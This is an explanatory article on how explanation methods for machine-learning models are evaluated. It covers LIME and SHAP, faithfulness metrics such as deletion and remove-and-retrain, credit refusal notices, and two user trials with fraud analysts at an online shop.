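# Testing explanation methods with people on real tasks or with algorithmic metrics

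## Two ways to test an explanation method

An explanation method is a procedure for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Researchers develop these methods because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are often too complex for even specialists to follow. The field, called explainable artificial intelligence or interpretable machine learning, has many competing methods and no agreed way to rank them.

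Researchers test explanation methods in two broad ways. In an end-to-end evaluation, people do a task using explanations, and the researchers score how well they do it. In a modular evaluation, the researchers test one part of the system, usually the explanation algorithm, and score it with a metric computed without users.

### From a fraud alert to its outcome

Suppose an online shop uses a model to detect fraud. The model reads a transaction record and returns a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, high enough to trigger an alert. An explanation method then lists what affected the score: the amount raised it most, followed by a delivery address the customer had never used and a mismatch between the countries of the card and the buyer's internet connection, while the age of the account lowered it a little. A fraud analyst reads the transaction record beside a bar chart of the list and approves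 or declines the payment. Weeks later, the shop learns whether the cardholder disputed the charge.

The example has six links, and a researcher can take a measurement at any of them.

| Link | What a test at this point measures | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How well the score separates fraud from honest purchases | Nobody |
| Explanation | Whether the listed features really drove the score | Nobody |
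| Display | Whether readers take the right values from the chart | Any readers |
| User | Whether a reader can predict what the model will do | Lay people or analysts |
| Decision | The share of correct decisions and the time each one takes | Analysts |
| Outcome | Money lost to fraud and honest sales refused | Analysts working on real transactions |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) present a similar pipeline in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They say two of its steps are poorly understood: how a user interprets an explanation, and how the user turns that interpretation into a decision. Computed metrics don't measure either step.

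Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, compare the options with software testing. Programmers test each component in isolation (unit tests), then groups of components (integration tests), then the finished application (system tests), and finally check whether the application meets its users' needs (acceptance tests). A modular evaluation corresponds to a unit test, and an end-to-end evaluation covers system and acceptance tests. As in software, testing only the whole makes it hard to locate a fault. If analysts do no better with the bar chart than without it, the result alone does not show whether the list was wrong, the chart was confusing or the analysts ignored both.

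### Feature attribution, LIME and SHAP

The list in the example is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Two methods of this kind appear throughout the research on evaluation.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of one input and collects the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model is usually linear and uses only a few features, and its coefficients are the attribution.

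Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from a baseline, the model's expected output when no feature values are known, and divides the difference between that baseline and the actual output among the features. Under a rule from game theory, each feature's share is the average change in expected output when its value is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

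Suppose that the average score over all transactions is 0.02. SHAP then has 0.79 to divide for the alert at 0.81. It might give 0.34 to the amount, 0.25 to the address, 0.24 to the country mismatch and −0.04 to the age of the account, which together make up the 0.79. For a linear model with independent features the calculation is short:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, wᵢ its weight in the model, xᵢ its value in this transaction and E[xᵢ] its average value. With a weight of 0.0004 per euro and an average purchase of 60 euros, a purchase of 900 euros contributes 0.0004 × 840, or about 0.34. If the baseline were instead the average of all purchases above 500 euros, the same purchase would contribute much less.

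LIME's coefficients need not add up in this way. Lundberg and Lee attribute the difference to how LIME weights the altered copies, which its designers decided by rule of thumb. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. Anyone who runs both methods can therefore get two different lists for one alert, and needs a reason to prefer one.

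### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the available tests into three levels, and later authors have widely kept its names for these levels.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy metric, a formal property chosen to stand in for the quality of an explanation. For example, researchers commonly delete the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind of evaluation most appropriate where earlier experiments with people had already validated the kind of explanation being tested. They also allowed it for methods still too immature for a user study, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Their first condition is demanding, since a shorter list of features counts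 as a better explanation only if someone has shown that people do better with shorter lists.

Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. For the fraud alert, a participant would see the transaction and the bar chart, with the score hidden, and guess whether the model had raised an alert. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and name a change to the input that would change the output.

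In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task. For example, fraud analysts decide on real transactions, and researchers score their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. They also count experiments in which experts do a simpler or partial version of the task, which saves time and attracts more volunteers. A study with this label may therefore not have tested the full task.

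Functionally grounded tests are modular evaluations, and application-grounded tests, at least in their full form, are end-to-end evaluations. The middle level is a compromise, which *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes as a relaxed version of the application-grounded kind. It costs less, has a far larger pool of potential participants and lets the researcher control features of the task such as its complexity. But it tests only some of the steps between an explanation and a real decision. An analyst who correctly predicts every one of the model's alerts may still approve fraudulent payments, because predicting an alert and judging whether it is right are different skills.

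Some tests don't fit neatly into any of the three levels. Chen and colleagues recommend replacing the user with an algorithm that attempts a simulated version of the real task. Such a test involves no people, but it still measures success at a task.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Different tests can rank the same explanations differently because they measure different properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. A third property, usefulness, is how much an explanation improves a user's performance on a stated task. Usefulness depends on the use case, meaning specific users doing a specific task with a stated measure of success, so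 an explanation that helps an analyst may not help the engineer who maintains the model.

Guided Backpropagation, a method that draws heat maps for image classifiers, produces explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Its maps trace crisp outlines of the object in the picture, which is what one would expect a competent classifier to use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a test in which researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the map each time. The map grew noisier, but its edges stayed clear even after every layer had been randomized. A map that depends so little on the model can't explain much about it, and the textbook describes the method as close to an edge detector. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in a courtroom, where a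 judge takes it for the actual reasoning behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's decisions. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users learn to trust the classifier when the highlights look sensible and distrust it when they look odd, so their decisions improve. Yet the highlights always misrepresent what the classifier relied on. The example is fictional and extreme, but the same effect requires only a slight correlation between how good an explanation looks and whether the model is right. Because unfaithful explanations can help users in this way, better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness.

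An explanation can also look wrong but be faithful, as in an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. The students saw the predictions first without explanations and then with LIME's. The explanations highlighted the background, although one would expect them to highlight the animal.

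Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The implausible explanations were useful because they exposed the classifier's fault. However, the same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs again. A control group that looked twice without explanations would have shown how much.

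An explanation can easily be faithful to a model without being useful to the person reading it. For example, a fraud model with 300 inputs has 300 exact SHAP values for each alert, but an analyst with one minute per case can do little with them. Ribeiro and colleagues argue more generally that users can't be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds of features contribute to it, even if they can see every weight.

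Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility. Chen and colleagues warn that a good faithfulness score does not show that an explanation will help anyone in practice.

### Cost and coverage

Metrics have large practical advantages. A researcher can compute the same metric for many methods on the same model and data, repeat the calculation exactly, and add more metrics later with little extra work. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) names Quantus and AI Explainability 360 as two of the few software libraries that offer metrics for validating explanation methods. It lists computed properties including faithfulness, sensitivity to changes in the model's parameters, and agreement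 with formal axioms that a sound method must satisfy.

Studies with users come closer to measuring what an organization wants to know, but they are expensive and hard to run. Experts' time costs money, experiments on people usually require ethical approval, and a team that finds a flaw in its design cannot easily repeat the study. Sokol and Vogt, whose evidence includes two trials with fraud analysts, also argue that the findings tend not to generalize beyond the context of the study. They would use user studies only to test how a system presents and delivers an explanation, and would validate the underlying algorithm separately, mostly by computation.

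*Trustworthy Machine Learning* instead emphasizes that an explanation is an intermediate step towards a further goal, such as repairing a model or learning from it, and that evaluation must at some point include people who pursue that goal. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats a high metric score as proof of usefulness, but they differ on how much to trust a metric before anyone has compared it with users' performance. Chen and colleagues offer a workable answer, which is that a team should check whether the proxy metric correlated with success in the use case. If it did, later teams can use the metric with more confidence to discard poor candidates before paying for a user study.

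Each such check covers only one use case. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a measure in each cell of how well the method served the task. Statistical analysis of the table could then show what makes tasks need similar explanations. Their candidates included the user's expertise and available time. A shop choosing a method for its fraud analysts could use results from a hospital ward where doctors decide under similar time pressure, but only if the methods ranked in the same order for both tasks, a property known as ranking transfer. They conceded that filling the table would be costly, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

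## Faithfulness metrics and the case for testing one part at a time

Faithfulness metrics are easier to run than an evaluation in a real application. They may also be necessary, if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that tests with people cannot establish faithfulness. But the many metrics researchers have proposed often rank the same explanations differently.

### Deletion and insertion

Most faithfulness metrics work by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest. The best-known version comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a paper on explaining image classifiers. Most researchers at the time compared heat maps with regions or boxes that people had drawn around objects. The RISE team objected that this takes a lot of human effort and cannot show whether a heat map gives the true cause of the model's decision. Their deletion metric needs no drawings:

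1. Rank the features (here, pixels) from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked features with a neutral value, such as zero, and run the model again.
3. Replace the next features as well, and continue until nothing of the original input remains.
4. Plot the model's output against the share of features replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is a good score because it means the output fell sharply once the model lost the features at the top of the list.

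The same test works for the fraud alert with a score of 0.81. Suppose two explanations rank its four features in opposite orders, and the researcher replaces each feature with its average value.

| Order of replacement | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, address, country mismatch, account age | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Account age, country mismatch, address, amount | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

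The area for the top row is ¼ × (0.81/2 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.02/2), or about 0.27. The explanation that puts the amount first therefore scores best.

In the reverse test, insertion, the researcher starts with an image that contains almost no information, such as a heavily blurred copy, and restores the pixels in order of importance. A larger area under the curve is now better.

Both metrics are still in use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents an explanation method that directly optimizes the areas under the two curves, and compares it with other methods on 1,000 images using the insertion area minus the deletion area. A method built to do well on a metric needs some other evidence that its explanations are faithful. The paper notes that the two curves can be sensitive to their settings, and for the best-performing methods it also measures the smallest change that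 makes the classifier predict a different class.

### The choice of replacement value

The most important of these settings is the value that replaces a deleted feature. For example, an explanation might address why the model f = 3a + b outputs 7 when a = 1 and b = 4.

| Replacement values | Fall from replacing a | Fall from replacing b | Feature that matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 3 | 4 | b |
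| The means, a = 0 and b = 3 | 3 | 1 | a |

With zeros as the replacement values, an explanation that ranks b first has a deletion area of 3.25 and one that ranks a first has 3.75, so the explanation with b first scores better. With the means, the areas are 5.5 and 4.5, so it scores worse, even though the model, the input and both explanations are the same. Using zero compares the input with one where the feature is absent, while using the mean compares it with a typical input. The definition of deletion doesn't determine which comparison is right.

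Explanation methods also involve a choice of replacement values. Multiplying each weight by the value of its input gives 3 for a and 4 for b. SHAP, with the means as replacement values, gives 3 for a and 1 for b. Each method scores better when the metric uses the same replacement values as the method, so comparing their scores partly measures how well each method matches the metric.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for linear models. If the metric replaces features with zero, the methods with the best possible deletion score include gradient times input, the calculation that gave 3 and 4 above. If the metric instead adds random noise to each feature, the best methods include saliency, which uses the gradient alone. When the noise is the same size for every feature, its effect on a linear model's output depends on the weights but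 not on the input values.

They found the same instability in ResNet50, a deep network that is a standard image classifier. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and repeated this with different replacement values, including noise, a single constant and the average of the surrounding pixels. The deletion ranking changed so much that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the replacement.

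The insertion ranking was steadier, but for a bad reason: explanations earned 80% of their insertion score on images very unlike the network's training data. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, and the explanations that did best were those that made it resemble the training data in the fewest steps. Picard and colleagues also looked for a replacement that removes information without making the image strange, but none of the usual ones did both. The network still confidently predicted a class in most cases when the image contained only replacement values.

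When a model's output falls on a strange image, the model may have lost information it had used, or it may be unable to handle such an input. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, and then in random order. The classifier's accuracy fell faster with the random order, so by this metric the random order scored as a better explanation than Grad-CAM's. This is probably because random masking damages every part of the picture at once, while Grad-CAM's order removes one region and leaves the rest intact.

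### Removing features and retraining

One remedy is to retrain the model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call this ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They remove the top-ranked features throughout the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy it loses. A large loss means that the ranking picked out informative features. On artificial data, where they knew which features were informative, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the informative ones began to disappear.

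Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every explanation method at every level of removal. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new model may rely on features that the original did not use. Suppose two columns of a dataset are identical and the original model uses only one of them. A faithful explanation identifies that column. If the researcher removes it and retrains, the new model learns from the copy and loses no accuracy, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

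Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another fault in ROAR. They altered finished attribution maps with operations that used neither the model nor the data, and so could not add information about the model. The ROAR scores often improved anyway. Across three image datasets, blurrier maps tended to score better, so a method can rank higher just by producing smoother maps.

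### Testing the metrics

If metrics disagree, a researcher needs a reason to trust one over another. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain why a classifier had rated a sentence from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", as positive. LIME, one of the four, ranked last on a metric that measures how much of the classifier's confidence remains when only the top-ranked words are kept, but first on a metric that counts how many words must be removed before the predicted class changes.

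Their proposed solution is to measure a metric's diagnosticity, which is the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

F is the metric, and u and v are two explanations of the same output. Choosing at random would give 50% if there were no ties.

Nobody knows the true explanation of a deep network's output, so Chan and colleagues built pairs of explanations in which one was very likely to be more faithful than the other. The likely more faithful one came from an established method such as LIME, and the other gave each word a random number. If the chance that the random explanation is the more faithful one is less than ε, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true value, apart from sampling error. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers,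 one built on the language model BERT and the other a smaller convolutional network (CNN).

| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability after removing the top-ranked words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability when only the top-ranked words remain | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
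| Monotonicity | Correlation of importance with probability as words return one by one | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | Correlation of importance with probability as words disappear | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words | Share of words to remove before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Top word | Whether removing one word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last figure is so low because most explanations tie at zero. Removing one word seldom changes the predicted class, so the metric usually cannot rank one explanation above another. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency performed best overall and needed only five runs of the model, and Chan and colleagues recommend using both.

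Even these two failed to rank the real explanation above random numbers in about a quarter of the pairs. Telling two good methods apart is presumably harder, but the experiment did not test that. Averaging scores over a thousand inputs can reduce random errors, but not a bias that favours the same methods on every input, such as the bias from the replacement value.

The estimate also assumes that established methods are more faithful than random numbers. That is plausible for most of them, but Guided Backpropagation's maps barely change when a network's weights are randomized, so an established method can carry little information about the model. The estimate is partly circular too, because word omission, one of the methods supplying the "faithful" explanations, scores each word by how much the probability falls when that word is removed. This is almost the same calculation as comprehensiveness.

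*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a stricter design for explanations that language models write in words. The researchers edit models' knowledge and use the edited models to build pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful. The edits give them a causal reason to call one explanation more faithful, so they do not have to compare it with random numbers. Metrics with a continuous score were more diagnostic than those with a yes-or-no score, which fits the poor result for the top-word metric.

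### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the metrics don't all measure the same quantity, in which case better measurement may not settle these disputes. They construct a model with four features that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They then compare three explanations, labelled A, B and C here.

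| Explanation | Top two features | Error in predicting the four falls | Score with only the top two kept | Score with the top two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

Explanation A predicts the effect of each single removal perfectly, so it scores best on infidelity, which averages the squared errors of such predictions. B scores best on sufficiency because its two features produce the highest score by themselves. C scores best on comprehensiveness because removing its features lowers the score most. The winners differ because the features interact, not because of measurement error. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1.

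According to Shanklin and colleagues, the cause is that feature attributions are ambiguous. A list of important words may mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. A feature's score may predict how much the output will change without that feature, or may only give its place in a ranking. Each metric tests one interpretation. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight common criteria fit a single formula and differ only in which altered inputs they compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the comparisons. ROAR falls outside the formula because it changes the model as well as the input.

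Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, found a similar split on real tasks. They compared explanations that score single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases, using two language models on fact checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another. To make the comparison fair, they removed or kept the same number of words for each type. Single-word explanations did better on comprehensiveness, and phrase pairs did better on sufficiency. A team that reported only one of these metrics would recommend a different type of explanation depending on which metric it chose.

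### Notices that explain why credit was refused

If every metric tests a different claim, the choice between metrics depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues examine in detail the case of credit refusals in the United States, where a creditor that refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The regulator's official interpretation says that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. The notices are meant to help applicants correct errors or improve a later application, and to discourage discrimination, on the theory that it is less likely when creditors must explain their decisions.

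Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve and divides the difference between their scores among the factors, using one of several variants of the Shapley calculation behind SHAP. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to ranking possible notices by a particular faithfulness metric, and then examine two choices made in defining that metric.

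The reference profile plays the same role as the replacement values in the example with a and b, and the setting largely justifies the choice of profile. A notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with an applicant who only just qualified. This comparison also shows applicants where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input. Because the rules also permit other references, such as the average of all applicants in a second example from the regulator, the main argument for a borderline reference is the purpose of the notice.

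How to treat interactions between factors remains open. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally:

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
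| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but the applicant would gain more from correcting either of the other two factors. If the credit use figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would show no effect for either factor. The law has no rule for dividing a joint effect, and Shanklin and colleagues do not offer one. They conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking must explain why what applicants learn should depend on shares of responsibility.

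In this case, a modular test can't be fully separated from how the explanation will be used. The calculation involves no applicants, but choosing a sensible reference profile requires knowing what applicants will do with the notice.

### The argument for modular testing

Despite these problems with the metrics, there are two strong arguments against relying on user studies alone. The first is that even a large gain in users' accuracy can't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights punctuation whenever the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier sorts reviews as positive or negative and is right 80 times in 100. A user who always accepts its answer is also right 80 times. A user who reverses the answer whenever punctuation is highlighted is right every time, although every highlight misrepresents how the classifier worked.

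Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that compare explanations with the features people consider correct, because a model may have used something else. An experiment by Wang and Wang supports them. They trained a simple linear model to recognize handwritten digits, so its weights exactly explained each prediction. They then raised the weight of the top-left corner pixel equally for every digit. This raised each digit's score by the same amount, so the predictions and the accuracy of 79.51% did not change. They evaluated the explanations with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies inside a box drawn around the digit. The Pointing Game score fell from 100% to zero, even though the explanations were faithful to both versions of the model.

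Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal metrics assume each part of the input contributes independently. They do not necessarily endorse this assumption, and the four-feature model above violates it. They also expect any explanation simpler than the model to be unfaithful for some inputs, so a single counterexample proves little. They think researchers should measure how faithful a method is and find out for which models, tasks and inputs it is faithful enough to use.

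The other argument is that a team result, meaning the joint performance of a user and a model, cannot by itself show which part failed, as in the earlier example of analysts who did no better with a bar chart. Sokol and Vogt divide an explanation system into the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the display that presents it, and the communication through which the user receives it and may ask for more. They want researchers to validate each part separately before testing the whole. The algorithm itself may have several parts with their own settings. LIME, for example, has separate parts for defining the features, generating the altered copies and fitting the simple model.

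Suppose fraud analysts make worse decisions with LIME than without it. LIME may have generated unrealistic transactions, the chart may have hidden whether each feature counted for or against fraud, or the analysts may have had no time to read the chart. The explanation may even have been accurate and the fraud model poor. Each problem needs a different fix. A success is just as hard to interpret, because a clear display can make up for a weak explanation algorithm. A control group that sees placebo explanations helps show whether the content mattered, but not which component made it good or bad.

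Separate tests also save work. Sokol and Vogt say that if researchers have already studied a type of explanation and its display with users, the designer of a new algorithm for that type can test only the algorithm's output. Their example is counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what change to the input would have changed the result. This shortcut assumes that the earlier findings still hold for the new users and task. Sokol and Vogt themselves have doubts about generalizing from user studies, so the shortcut is safest when the new setting closely resembles the old one.

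Sokol and Vogt would also skip the faithfulness test for models that are interpretable by design, because they consider those models' explanations truthful from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree, citing attention weights, the numbers that control how strongly a neural network draws on each word. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. The exemption is reasonable for a short decision tree, where the user sees the entire model, but much harder to justify for attention weights, which are only one part of a large network.

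### The reply from usefulness

The reply to both arguments is that a faithful explanation may still be useless. Sokol and Vogt accept this, calling an explanation that is effective but incorrect dangerous, and one that is correct but ineffective a wasted effort. Their review of earlier studies includes cases where explanations had no effect on users or made their performance worse. In one, people shown a drawing of a decision tree wrongly took the feature at the top to be the most important. The drawing showed the model exactly, so a faithfulness metric could not have found the problem. They also mention underground railway maps, which distort distances and directions but help passengers plan a journey. A more accurate map might help passengers less.

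The strength of this reply depends on the purpose of the explanation. If a shop only wants its analysts to catch more fraud, their decisions are the outcome that matters. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider it important to evaluate usefulness in some applications. But if the law requires a lender to state its real reasons, a false notice is unacceptable even if it helps many applicants.

Even then, a faithful explanation can omit what a person needs to know. In the credit example, the notice that names late payments and inquiries gets the highest possible score on the metric that matches the Wells Fargo procedure, but an applicant whose credit use was misreported would still not know to check that figure. Researchers could discover this by giving applicants files that contain errors and counting how many they find using the notice.

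## Fraud analysts tested twice with the same explanations

The result of a user test depends heavily on its design. Two trials of the same explanation methods at the same online shop reached different conclusions. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, reported that showing fraud analysts the model's score made their decisions worse, and that adding explanations recovered part of the loss. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested the same three analysts again under more realistic conditions and found that the score helped but the explanations did not.

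The shop's model, a large collection of decision trees, gave every transaction a score from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approved transactions that scored below 500, which were 82.1% of the total, and declined those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts reviewed the transactions in between, where the model was least certain. Both trials used past transactions from this middle range, so the researchers already knew which were fraudulent.

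The trials compared LIME, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that quickly calculates exact values for models made of decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a transaction through each tree and credits each feature with the change in the prediction wherever the tree tests that feature. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. All three methods used the same display, so any difference between them had to come from the content of the explanations.

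### The first trial

The analysts worked in three stages. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. This design separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the score. Jesus and colleagues used 200 transactions in each of the first two stages and 300 for each explanation method. About half of the transactions they selected were fraudulent, so guessing would be right about half the time.

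| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest sales declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts faster but no more accurate than guessing. With explanations they did better than with the score alone, though still worse than with only the data.

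However, none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The team had chosen the number of transactions to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, and the largest gain was less than 9 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that explanations had significantly improved accuracy in the first trial. That overstates the contrast between the trials, because adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy in either one.

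The three methods also gave quite different reasons for the same scores. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of their listed features in common, and LIME and SHAP had 41%. LIME used 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide quickly, but the trial found no significant difference in accuracy between the methods.

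### Four requirements for a realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues designed the second trial around four requirements for an application-grounded study:

1. The participants do the real task, and the measure of success reflects what the organization wants.
2. The data come from the real setting.
3. The participants are people with relevant expertise who do this work.
4. The comparisons isolate the effect of the explanation, with enough cases and a suitable statistical analysis.

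The first three come from *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which separately called for groups with and without explanations. Together they exclude most user studies of explanations, which use simplified tasks or participants without the relevant expertise.

A study can meet the first three requirements and still not show whether explanations help. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a trial in which five anaesthetists used recorded surgical data to predict dangerously low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. No group saw the predictions alone, so the trial could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

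The first fraud trial included that comparison and tested real analysts. But it contained far more fraud than the analysts normally saw, and every error counted equally, regardless of the money involved. Analysts also had to approve or decline each transaction, although in their normal work they could escalate a suspicious one to a senior colleague. The second trial changed all three of these conditions.

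| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure of correct decisions | Accuracy | Percent Dollar Regret |
| Available decisions | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant features |
| Transactions per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about the explanations | The same in every condition |
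| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

### Percent Dollar Regret

Percent Dollar Regret is the share of possible revenue that a shop loses through wrong decisions. The calculation starts with each decision's value as a multiple of the transaction value v.

An honest sale brings in v immediately. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that the customer would later spend another 3v, because the shop's records showed customers returning 2.3 times a year on average. Approving an honest sale is therefore worth 4v.

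Declining an honest sale loses only part of this amount. The customer may pay with another card, so the team assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale. The analysts thought customers seldom left for good, so the team set that probability at 10%. The expected loss is 0.5v from the current sale and 0.1 × 3v from future ones, or 0.8v in total.

Approving a fraud costs 3v. This covers the refund, the lost goods and the card company's fees, as well as the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining a fraud brings in nothing and loses nothing. Over a set of transactions, the regret is:

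PDR = (0.8 × value of honest sales declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest sales)

The paper states the cost of a missed fraud as −3, but its formula adds this number to the losses. As written, the formula would lower the regret each time an analyst missed a fraud. The appendix describes the number as a penalty of three times the transaction value, so the formula needs a positive 3.

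Suppose two analysts each review 100 transactions of $100, of which 85 are honest and 15 are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400, or $34,000.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sales declined | 10 | 17 |
| Frauds approved | 8 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 78% |
| Loss from honest sales declined | $800 | $1,360 |
| Loss from frauds approved | $2,400 | $1,500 |
| Percent Dollar Regret | 9.4% | 8.4% |

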